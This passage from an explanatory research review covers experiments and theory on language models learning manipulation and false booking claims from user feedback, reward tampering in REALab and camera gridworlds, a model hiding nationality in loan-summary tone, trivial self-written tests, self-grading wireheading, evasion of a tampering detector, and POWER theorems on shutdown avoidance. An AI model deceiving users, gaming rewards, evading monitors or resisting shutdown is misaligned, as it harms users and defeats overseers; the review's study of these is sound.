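The closest later experiments use language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When harmful replies could win over every user, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence in therapy-like conversations and to claim that failed bookings had gone through. In a further test of the therapy setting, where only 2% of users rewarded such replies, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and behaved appropriately with the rest.

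Short-sighted training would not have prevented this. The therapy conversations had only one reply, so the reward for manipulation arrived immediately. Short-sighted training can hide from a learner the benefit of changing next month's users, but not the benefit of misleading the person about to rate its answer. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as 10 steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the null result is weak evidence about what better long-horizon methods would produce.

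The remedies were again unreliable. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the therapy results, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change.

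All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues say that repeating the experiment with real people would be costly and might be unethical. A common worry is that such simulations are unrealistic. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which optimised language models for simulated audiences, notes that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims, which might reduce the problem.

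Meta has since run a milder version with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million conversations with the company's chatbot to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji. They then trained a larger model using this reward together with rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each of three versions answered at least a million prompts in a live trial. Giving the heart reward a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, while the helpfulness score fell by 4%. With a weight of 0.3, the rate of hearts rose by 28% and the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

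The model also learned to say goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% at the lower weight and 2.8% at the higher, where the model sometimes repeated its farewells turn after turn. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have received one. The error resembles the one in the Q-learning experiment, where cooperating looked good because the agent mostly did it when conditions were already good. But the trial shows a model exploiting a flaw in a predictor of users' reactions rather than learning to change its users over time, because the reward model was trained beforehand on past conversations.

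*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in production, describes reward models of this type as unsuitable for direct optimisation in online reinforcement learning, partly because users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The chatbots' developers therefore use the models' scores only to help rank candidate replies.

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, study a case closer to the news simulation's changing audience. They propose that users choose models that suit their politics, that the models then learn from those users, and that the resulting differences attract even more one-sided audiences. To test the middle step, they trained pairs of identical models on synthetic feedback, one from an audience of 90% Democrats and the other from an audience of 90% Republicans.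 Over five runs for each of three model families, the two models in a pair gave different answers to 12% to 41% of 160 unseen survey questions on which the parties disagree strongly.

Some of that divergence may be training noise, because Törnberg and colleagues did not compare pairs of models trained on the same audience. But the average difference was in the expected political direction in every run. They ran the full cycle only in a simulation, based partly on these results and partly on an experiment in which people chose between AI systems. The simulation shows shift, but it does not show that any model pursues an incentive to cause it, since nothing in the training rewards a model for attracting an audience that is easier to please.

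As a countermeasure, Törnberg and colleagues propose pooling feedback across audiences. Like context swapping, this weakens the link between a model's behaviour and the data it learns from next. In a smaller model, replacing each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole population cut the share of differing answers from 31.9% to 3.8%, although they ran each condition only once. A model trained on pooled feedback learns from the same mixture throughout, unlike a recommender that moves between diverging audiences. However, it can no longer adapt to its own users, which is often why a company collects their feedback.

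## Reward tampering: building an environment where it is possible

A recommender that makes its users easier to predict is interfering with the source of its feedback. In Krueger and colleagues' simulations, however, the recommender could not alter the score itself, because the program always counted clicks correctly. Two theoretical arguments suggest that capable agents would have reason to tamper with the score. Most simulators make this impossible, so to test the idea, researchers first had to build environments where tampering was possible.

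### Following the arrows to the reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways an agent can tamper with its reward. It can change the reward function, for example by rewriting the program that computes it or by influencing the people whose feedback trains it. It can also corrupt the function's input, for example by covering a sensor. According to the paper, tampering is an instrumental goal, meaning a way of obtaining reward, only if the agent can cause the tampering and the tampering increases the reward it observes.

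They study this with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect three types of node. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds the quantities it maximises, and circles everything else. A solid arrow means one node can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

One of their diagrams shows a Markov decision process with states S₁, S₂ and S₃, rewards R₁, R₂ and R₃, and actions A₁ and A₂. Each state has an arrow to its own reward and to the next state, and each action has an arrow to the next state. For the first action, one reads the diagram as follows:

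1. The only arrow out of A₁ leads to S₂.
2. From S₂, one arrow leads to R₂ and another to S₃, which leads to R₃.
3. S₂ and S₃ therefore lie on a path from the decision to a reward, so influencing them may be an instrumental goal.
4. No path leads from A₁ to S₁ or R₁, so influencing those cannot be one.

This agent has nothing to tamper with, because the rule that turns states into rewards is fixed. Suppose instead that the rule is a program on a computer the agent can access. The program becomes a node F₂ with an arrow to R₂, and A₁ gains an arrow to F₂. The new path A₁ → F₂ → R₂ lets the agent affect its reward without doing the task. One remedy that Everitt and colleagues examine is current-RF optimisation, in which the agent judges future states by its current reward function and so gains no direct benefit from changing it.

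Such a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot establish one, because an arrow means only that one quantity may depend on another. The room with the control panel, for example, has the same diagram whether the panel gives a reward of 10 or 1.3, but tampering is worthwhile only at 10.

### What a reward stands for

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make a stronger claim about an idealised agent that must learn its goal from its observations. They argue that no observation can show the agent whether a reward stands for something in the world or for the sending of the reward itself.

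Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it collects an apple. One hypothesis is that the reward depends on collecting apples, and another is that it is whatever number arrives through the reward channel. The two hypotheses predict the same rewards as long as the agent leaves the channel alone. If the agent alters the channel so that a 10 arrives without an apple, the apple hypothesis predicts a reward of 0 and the channel hypothesis predicts 10. The agent receives 10. Such tests can only count against the apple hypothesis, so the agent has a reason to take control of the channel.

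Getting from this ambiguity to actual interference requires further assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about why it receives reward, including the hypothesis that only the signal matters.
- It does not start out with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
- It plans under uncertainty, and testing the hypotheses is cheap enough to be worthwhile.
- Some available course of action gives it control of the signal, and nobody manages to prevent this.

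The usual toy agent cannot satisfy the first or third assumption. Its Q-table estimates how good actions are but contains no hypotheses about where reward comes from, and the agent explores at random rather than to answer a specific question. The second assumption has no clear meaning for such an agent. The experimenter controls only the fourth, because it depends mainly on the environment.

A toy agent that tampers has probably stumbled on an action that raised its reward and learned to repeat it, which is a simpler mechanism than the one Cohen and colleagues describe. A toy agent's failure to tamper is also little evidence of what an agent would do if it could work out the benefits of tampering without trying it.

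Cohen and colleagues also discuss several proposed remedies and their concerns about them. The remedies include short-sighted training, imitation of humans, and risk aversion, which is the approach behind Cohen's pessimistic agent.

### Feedback made of blocks

In a standard simulator, the program that runs the environment passes the reward directly to the learning algorithm, and no action can change it on the way. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) calls this the secure feedback assumption. An agent in such a simulator cannot tamper with its reward channel, so the absence of tampering is not evidence about what its incentives would be elsewhere.

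Their formal alternative is the Corrupt Feedback MDP, which extends a Markov decision process with queries, feedback and a corruption function c. Each step works as follows:

1. In state s, the agent takes an action and sends a query k to a supervisor.
2. The supervisor replies with the true feedback d.
3. The action takes the world to a new state s′.
4. The agent receives c(s′, k, d), which may differ from d.

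In ordinary reinforcement learning, the query is the action the agent takes and the feedback is its reward. Secure feedback is the special case in which c always returns d unchanged. The formalism also distinguishes between the feedback that trains the agent and the true reward that experimenters use to evaluate it, much as the gridworld suite did with its hidden scores.

REALab does this in three-dimensional simulated environments. It has no reward channel, so all feedback has to pass through physical objects called registers. The main type of register is a pair of blocks that stores a number as the distance between them along one axis. A program writes a number by moving the second block, and the agent then receives the reading. But the agent can also push, carry or throw the blocks.

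If the agent moves the second block, it corrupts only one reading, because the program repositions that block at the next write. Moving the first block corrupts every later reading, because the program keeps placing the second block relative to where the first one originally stood. If the agent drags the first block 20 units farther from the second, each reading is 20 too high, so a true reward of 1 reads as 21.

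The main task is to collect apples. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a door, which the agent opens by standing on a sensor, is worth 10 but ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent ignored the apples, went straight to the registers and carried them off.

Kumar and colleagues measure tampering as the gap between the number written to a register and the number read from it. They acknowledge that they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the register working, since an agent may simply bump into a block, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

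### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used REALab to test a two-part remedy. The first part replaces rewards with approval. A supervisor rates each action by how useful it will be in the long run, and the agent maximises only its next rating, with a discount factor of 0. In the second part, decoupling, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, performs one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

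Suppose collecting an apple deserves a rating of 1 and pushing a register deserves 0, but pushing adds 10 to whatever rating arrives. If the agent asks about the action it takes, it sees 1 for the apple and 10 for the push, so it learns to push. With decoupling, an agent that pushes with probability p sees the extra 10 equally often whichever action it asks about. The average rating is then 1 + 10p for the apple and 10p for the push, so the apple's average is higher by 1 however often the agent pushes.

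For policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, the proof is short. The update is proportional to the observed rating times ∇log π(k), the direction that makes the queried action k more likely. If δ(k) is the true rating and c is the corruption, then

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)]

The last factor is always zero, so on average the agent learns as if there were no corruption. The split on the right is valid because c does not depend on the query. It would fail for an action that raises only its own ratings, such as an assistant persuading its user that persuasion is good. Uesato and colleagues think the assumption is too strong for many real settings and say it may not hold in their REALab environments either. Their experiments therefore test whether the method works outside the conditions of the proof.

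The Q-learning version needs another correction. The agent asks most often about the actions it currently prefers, so some entries in its table change faster than others. Uesato and colleagues found that without a weighting to compensate for this, the algorithm can settle on tampering. This resembles the problem with the short-sighted Q-learner that cooperated with itself, whose table entries were averages over different periods.

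They counted an episode as tampering if the written and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
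| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent in the first row had nothing to gain from the registers, so its 6% rate is an estimate of how often agents tamper by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched this rate, but most of the improvement over standard training came from switching to short-sighted approval, before any decoupling. The agents that used approval alone collected apples as intended until their route brought them next to a register, and then they picked it up. In other tasks, the benefit of decoupling may depend on how close the opportunities to tamper are to the actions the task requires.

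The penalty for tampering relied on a neural network trained to detect it. When Uesato and colleagues tested the network on a separate agent, the network detected every episode of tampering. But an agent trained against the network learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without being detected.

Most of these figures are averages over only two random seeds, and the tampering rate of standard agents varied by 20% across three seeds. The approval ratings came from a neural network that had already learned the task with secure rewards. Uesato and colleagues thus tested what happens when an accurate supervisor's ratings are corrupted on the way to the agent, but did not address how to obtain accurate ratings.

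### Armstrong's camera

A simple grid is enough to make tampering possible, without three-dimensional physics. In 2015, Stuart Armstrong proposed a grid of 5 by 7 cells with six movable blocks and a hole in one corner. A robot earns a reward for pushing a block into the hole, and a camera watching the bottom row then ends the episode. The designers want only one block in the hole, but if the robot first pushes a block in front of the camera, it can push several more into the hole and earn a reward for each.

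The writer Gwern turned the proposal into a working program with help from another programmer. According to *DQN agent in toy control problem*, Armstrong suggested that each block pushed into the hole earn a reward with probability 0.99, but this made learning very slow, so Gwern lowered the probability to 0.8. The page also describes a limit of 1,000 steps, set because a robot that can only push might leave every block stuck against a wall.

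The program used a deep Q-network. The page says the agent seemed to learn to push a block into the hole within 3,000 actions and, by 30,000, to push one into the bottom row first, though it was hard to tell what the network had learned. Gwern's overview, *AI Risk Demos*, says more definitely that one can watch the agent learn the camera trick after perhaps 100,000 trials. Neither page reports how often the agent blocked the camera or compares the agent with one that had no reason to block it, so the program is better regarded as a demonstration than an experiment.

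Gwern also worried that the demonstration could mislead people. An agent of this type has to perform the trick by accident many times before learning it, so a viewer might conclude that someone would always notice in time. An agent that searches ahead through a model of the grid could find the trick without having tried it. It might also behave well until its model became accurate enough to include the camera, and then change suddenly. Such an agent is closer to the one Cohen and colleagues have in mind.

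Researchers at Google DeepMind later built a smaller version of the camera world. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to Armstrong's original post and does not cite Gwern's program. As in Uesato and colleagues' method, an agent trained with MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) maximises only its immediate reward plus an overseer's rating of how useful the action will be later. MONA does not use decoupling, but the rating must not depend on what the action turns out to cause.

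Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show why MONA should help. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a path leads from the current action through later states to later rewards, and the agent maximises all of these rewards. In MONA's diagram, the agent maximises only the current reward and approval, so it has no incentive to set up a trick that raises its reward later. But a path still leads from the action to the approval, so the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer.

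The grid has 4 by 4 cells and two boxes. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when the camera registers a box going in. A separate score, hidden from the agent, has the same step penalty but gives 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. Suppose the honest route takes 6 steps and the camera trick takes 20. The honest route earns 0.94 on both measures, while the trick earns 1.80 in visible reward and −0.20 on the separate score.

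The environment had only 16 cells, so Farquhar and colleagues could calculate the best policy for any planning horizon instead of training an agent. They took the approval ratings from a policy that performs the task as intended, and sometimes added random noise. An agent that looked one step ahead pushed in a single box, while agents with longer horizons blocked the camera. With noisy ratings, the one-step agent solved the task less reliably, but an agent with an intermediate horizon still performed well without blocking the camera. When it took two or three boxes to block the camera, agents could plan further ahead without doing so. Outside a toy environment, a designer would not know the fewest steps needed to tamper with the reward.

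These calculations rule out lack of exploration as the reason the one-step agent left the camera alone. Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, ten times with each method. Ordinary training converged on blocking the camera, and MONA converged on the intended behaviour. When they started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, it learned to stop blocking it. This is good evidence that MONA changes which behaviour training reinforces, and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the trick. But the overseer's approval was still based on the right answer, apart from noise.

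### Two-step tricks in language models

Farquhar and colleagues ran two further experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list already in order and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, the model received less measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

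In the other experiment, the model summarised a loan application, with a penalty for mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then made a decision from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that didn't use nationality could average at most 0.4. Models trained in the ordinary way exceeded that by giving the summary a more negative tone for one nationality. When Farquhar and colleagues swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, these models' performance fell sharply, while models trained with MONA were unaffected.

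In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary model still hid the information in its tone, which they attribute to a tendency to avoid mentioning nationality that predated training. So the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce hidden signals, but not that monitoring caused the model to hide the information.

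The ban on outcome-based approval also mattered. When the researchers rated each summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision, the trick came back even with short-sighted training, because the summary could influence the copy. Results were inconclusive in another environment, where two agents could collude across a series of auctions. The agents explored ways to collude but did not settle on one under either kind of training, probably because the learning problem was too complicated.

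Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot prevent a trick that takes only one step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

### When a model grades itself

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied perhaps the simplest one-step form of tampering, in which a model sets its own reward. "Wireheading" is an older name for reward tampering, taken from experiments in which rats stimulated the pleasure centres of their own brains.

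The researchers first proved a small theorem. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, an action that manipulates the measurement always yields 1, and task actions yield at most r, where r is less than 1. If manipulation is always available, it beats any task action by at least 1 − r. This holds for every discount factor, including 0, so making the agent short-sighted would not remove the incentive to manipulate.

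The experiment used two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared three conditions:

- **Control:** the model answers, and an external measure of accuracy sets the reward.
- **Honest:** the model also grades its own answer, but the external measure still sets the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's grade is its reward.

The tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each model trained for 500 rounds with REINFORCE, cycling through 100 examples. The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so they differed only in whether the grade affected the reward.

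Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. In the selfgrade condition, it was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right.

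In the honest condition, inflation was close to zero or negative for arithmetic and film reviews, but about 0.55 for summaries. The link between grade and reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92. The rest may be partly due to how the experiment measured accuracy. It scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words they share with a reference summary. A decent summary in different words can score low, so a model that gives it a high grade is not necessarily overconfident.

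The low accuracy in the selfgrade condition is less surprising than the inflated grades. The reward did not depend on the answer, so training did not push the model to improve its answers or keep them accurate. The experiment confirms that two small models will quickly exploit control of their own reward when doing so takes a single, obvious step, but it does not show that they would look for such control.

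### Evidence from the field

Incidents in which an AI system probes or interferes with its own scoring outside a toy environment could show that such behaviour occurs in practice, but they would not test either theoretical argument. The theorems concern agents that meet stated assumptions, and an incident cannot show whether a proof is correct. The agent's training may also have rewarded many things at once, and there is usually no matching run in which the scorer was out of reach or gave no advantage. The REALab and self-grading results were interpretable because they included that comparison. An agent that finds out how a scorer works has also not yet tampered with it, since it could use the same knowledge to do the task as intended.

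## Power-seeking theorems and attempts to measure power

In the tampering experiments, each agent had a particular reward and a particular way to interfere with it. Researchers who study power-seeking want results that also hold for agents whose goals nobody knows in advance. They start from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same things, such as money or staying in operation, because those things help with almost any goal. Turner and colleagues expressed part of this idea mathematically by defining an agent's power in a state as its ability to achieve a wide range of goals from there.

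### The definition of POWER

Turner and colleagues write the formal quantity in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

R is a reward function, R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s) is the value of s under the optimal policy for R. E is the average over reward functions drawn from some distribution. In effect, POWER measures how well an optimal policy would do on average, starting from s, if the goal were drawn at random. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot influence. The factor in front turns the discounted total into a weighted average of the rewards at later steps, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

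Suppose an agent must choose between entering a shutdown state, which it can never leave, and entering a hub. From the hub it must move to one of three other states, A, B or C, and stay there permanently. Each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The agent does not discount future rewards, so only its long-run average reward matters, and the reward for passing through the hub has no effect.

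The agent ends up in one of four final states. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability 1/4. The POWER of the shutdown state is the average of a single draw, 1/2. From the hub, the agent can choose the best of three draws. The chance that all three are below x is x³, so the expected maximum is 3/4. With n final states beyond the hub, it would be n/(n + 1).

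The chance that entering the hub is optimal is also 3/4, but this is a coincidence. If we squared every reward, the hub's POWER would fall to 3/5 and the shutdown state's to 1/3, but the chance that entering the hub is optimal would still be 3/4. That chance does depend on the agent's patience. With γ = 0, the agent compares only the reward for shutdown with the reward for the hub itself, and each is equally likely to be higher.

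### Swapping rewards

The theorem does not depend on uniform or independent rewards. Suppose shutdown is worth 0.9, A 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.1, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the rewards of shutdown and A, the agent enters the hub instead. The same swap works for every reward function that makes shutdown strictly best, and it never turns two different reward functions into the same one. Swapping shutdown's reward with B's or C's works the same way, so at least three times as many assignments of the rewards lead the agent to the hub as to shutdown. Of the 24 ways to assign these four rewards, 18 lead to the hub and 6 to shutdown.

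"Most reward functions" refers to this count. Turner and colleagues also use it to compare the POWER of two states, and they apply it to whole distributions over reward functions. They leave out ties, and "most" can mean as little as half.

The swap works because the agent's only option after shutdown, staying in one state, has a counterpart beyond the hub. In general, the futures available after one action must include a relabelled copy of those available after the other. If the agent discounts, the copy must match step by step, and Turner and colleagues describe such symmetries as hard to satisfy. Without discounting, only the long-run patterns must match, a condition that many more environments meet. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while a living player still has thousands of other long-run patterns available. For most reward functions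 one could define on the game, an optimal player who does not discount therefore avoids dying straight away, even though few of those functions resemble the real score.

The result is not true by definition, even though an agent with more POWER can do better on average. Turner and colleagues show this with a small counterexample. In a version with the same numbers, an agent can go straight to a fork between two permanent places, or go to a waiting room, where it can stay for good or move on to the fork. For a very patient agent, the waiting room has a POWER of 3/4 and the fork 2/3. But going to the waiting room is optimal only if staying there gives the highest reward of the three places, which happens one time in three. Otherwise, going straight to the fork is faster. POWER is based on an average over goals, so a large gain for a few goals can outweigh a small loss for many. An experimenter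 who finds that a state has high POWER still has to check whether optimal agents usually go there.

### Computing POWER in gridworlds

In 2022, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo computed POWER in a series of gridworlds, using software that Gladstone AI, a company Harris co-founded, later released as POWERplay. They drew an independent reward between 0 and 1 for every state, found the optimal policy, and averaged the results over many such reward functions. Harris calls the policies "learned", but the method was value iteration, which calculates state values from the known rules of the environment rather than by trial and error.

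On a 3 by 3 grid, POWER was highest in the centre and lowest in the corners. This is easy to check by hand for a very short-sighted agent, because as γ approaches 0, POWER becomes the expected best reward among the cells the agent can occupy on the next step. Counting the option to stay put, the agent can occupy three cells from a corner, four from an edge and five from the centre, so POWER approaches 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6 respectively. In a maze, short-sighted agents had the most POWER at junctions and the least at dead ends.

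For far-sighted agents, the highest POWER values moved to a few cells near the middle of the maze. Harris suggests this hints at competition, because several agents might want the same few cells. However, a result of Turner and colleagues implies that neighbouring cells in such a grid can differ in POWER by at most 1 − γ, which is only 0.01 at γ = 0.99, the highest γ in Harris's range. A very patient agent can reach the best cell from anywhere, so its starting cell matters little. Harris's animation rescales the colours for each γ, which makes these tiny differences look as large as the differences at lower γ.

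Harris and Suo then added a second agent. Agent H represents a human, and Agent A represents an AI that learns so much faster that the human seems to stand still. The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw a reward function for each agent.
2. Find H's optimal policy while A moves at random.
3. Freeze H's policy and find A's optimal policy against it.
4. From each pair of positions, calculate how well both agents do, and average over many draws.

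This gives each agent a POWER value for every pair of positions, and Harris measured the correlation between the two sets of values. On the 3 by 3 grid, it was about −0.5 when the agents' reward functions were unrelated, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, even though neither could block the other. When the agents always shared a reward function, the correlation was 1, which follows from the set-up. The correlation reached zero when they shared a reward function in about a fifth of the draws.

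In a maze of 31 cells, Harris found negative correlations again. He then forbade the agents from occupying the same cell. This made the correlation less negative among short-sighted agents, because both had less POWER when they were next to each other and so benefited from keeping apart. Among far-sighted agents, the correlation became more negative. A's POWER was highest where it could trap H in a dead end, an option that appeared rather suddenly as Harris raised γ.

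The negative correlation in the experiment without blocking came from giving both agents preferences about where the other one stood, so it does not show that agents with unrelated goals generally get in each other's way. Harris explains in a footnote that every pair of positions has its own random reward, so when A moves, the rewards available to H change completely. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and the agents could pass through each other, neither could affect the other. H's POWER would then depend only on H's position and A's only on A's, and the correlation over all 81 pairs would be exactly zero.

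The order of the calculation also puts H at a disadvantage, because H's policy is optimal only against an opponent that moves at random. Harris reports that A's initial policy affected the results fairly strongly in early tests.

### Is this experimental evidence?

Harris describes the findings as "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis". They are experimental in that nobody knew what the heat maps would look like before the computer drew them, and the trap in the maze surprised the people who found it. But the program computed the quantity that the theory defines, using the optimal policies that the theory assumes. If the centre of the grid had shown less POWER than a corner, the natural conclusion would have been that the program had a bug.

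The calculations show what the definition implies in environments too complicated to work out by hand, and they could refute a conjecture about POWER. Harris is more cautious in the last post of the series, calling the work a set of existence proofs based on anecdotal examples. Gladstone AI described the results as suggestive when it released the software.

A heat map also does not show any agent moving towards power. In a reply to a reader, Harris outlined an experiment to test for this by recording the POWER of every state an agent visits as it pursues its goal. Harris expects the values to rise as the agent gathers options, then fall as it uses them up to reach its goal. Running the experiment on agents that had learned by trial and error would also test trained policies.

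The shutdown example suggests another test. An experimenter could draw 1,000 reward functions, train an agent on each, and count how many agents enter the hub. About 750 would enter it if they were optimal, compared with about 500 if they moved at random. The count would show whether training had produced a tendency to enter the hub, and repeating it at several points during training would show when the tendency appeared.

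### From optimal policies to trained ones

Turner and colleagues also propose a version of POWER for agents that do not act optimally. For each reward function, it uses the value of the policy the agent would actually follow instead of the value of the optimal policy. They illustrate it with two rooms and an agent that has a huge number of possible actions. The left room has two exits, and half of the actions lead to each. The right room has three exits, but two of them can each be reached by only one action. An optimal agent has more POWER in the right room. An agent that learns by trying random actions will find both exits on the left but almost certainly only one on the right, so in practice it can achieve more in the left room.

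An imperfect agent that seeks options it can actually use may therefore do the opposite of what the theorem predicts for an optimal agent. Partly for this reason, Turner and colleagues warn that their results do not prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to make the theorem more applicable to trained agents. They note that it might not apply because an agent may not learn to optimise its training reward, a point they credit to a later essay by Turner, and because designers do not pick an agent's goals at random. They assume that the agent does learn some goal, model that goal as a reward function, and ask which reward functions are compatible with its training.

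The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in the states it visited during training are optimal. For example, an agent learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Its behaviour was compatible with a reward for getting the coin and with a reward for reaching the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent went to the end instead of to the coin.

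The proof concerns an agent in a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. Neither the shutdown state nor any other state the agent can reach from the new one appeared in training. Shuffling the rewards of these states therefore doesn't change the agent's training behaviour, so the shuffled reward function is still in the set. The swapping argument then works as before. If shutdown is optimal, swapping its reward with that of a state the agent can keep returning to makes shutdown worse than carrying on.

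The agent can collect the shutdown reward only once in this model, while it can collect the other state's reward repeatedly. The swap succeeds if the discounted number of visits to the other state is more than 1. With γ = 0.9, a state where the agent can stay forever qualifies if the agent can reach it within 22 steps. If n states qualify, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so nine such states are enough for 90%.

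To turn this share of goals into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. The step from optimal agents to trained ones depends mostly on this assumption, and CoinRun gives some reason to doubt it. In unfamiliar levels, the agent kept heading for the end of the level, a simple rule that had worked before but was now wrong. If training had picked a goal at random, the rewards for those levels would have been arbitrary, and the end would have been no more attractive than anywhere else. A bias towards simple rules could make shutdown avoidance more or less common than the proof suggests, depending on what the agent learned.

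The assumption that no familiar state is within reach is also restrictive. If a robot can return from the new situation to its usual workplace, training has already shaped its preferences about that workplace, and one cannot shuffle those freely. Krakovna and Kramar would like future work to relax both assumptions, among others. They trained no agents, but their assumption about random goals is testable. One could train many agents on the same task with different random seeds, place them in the same unfamiliar situation with an off-switch, and compare the share that avoid the switch with n/(n + 1).

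### What counts as a state

The number of options depends on what the modeller counts as a state, and this choice can make the effect disappear. Suppose that after shutdown the computer still logs the next of three possible commands, though the command does nothing, and that the modeller includes the log in the state. Shutdown then leads to three final states instead of one, each with its own random reward. Each side now has three final states, so shutdown is best half the time, and the hub no longer has more POWER.

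The physical situation is the same in both models. More generally, a modeler can add a full record of the agent's past actions to every state. If the agent always has the same number of distinct actions and never loses the ability to add to the record, the possible futures form a tree that branches equally everywhere. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, every state then has the same POWER.

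A chatbot can have this structure without any artificial log. Suppose its state is all the text it and a customer have written, including messages it sends after the customer has left. No message reduces the number of messages it can send later, so the chatbot can't gain or lose POWER by sending one. A defender of the theorem can reply that this is the right answer, because an agent in this model has no influence to gain or lose. If operators could cut the chatbot off, its options would shrink and the effect would return. The choice of state also determines what an agent's reward can depend on. In the model with the log, half the reward functions make shutdown optimal only because they assign different values to commands that nobody carries out.

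Few designers would choose such a reward function. Simpler reward functions should probably count for more than arbitrary ones, but the three-to-one majority in the original model came from counting them all equally. The effect might also hold under another weighting, but one would have to show this for that particular weighting.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the same weakness to propose a remedy. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem favours going there. The table shows how the shutdown example changes if the agent can stay in any state of Dreamland and the hub still leads to three places, which gives the hub a POWER of 3/4.

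| What follows shutdown | Final states | Chance that shutdown is best | POWER after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| One state, with the next command logged | 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| A Dreamland of nine states | 9 | 3/4 | 9/10 |

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If real agents would choose Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If agents would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what they will do, and it cannot show that they would avoid shutdown. The second is surely more plausible. The theorem would still hold, but it would be much less useful for predicting the behavior of agents that care about only a few features of the world.

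### From useful power to catastrophic power

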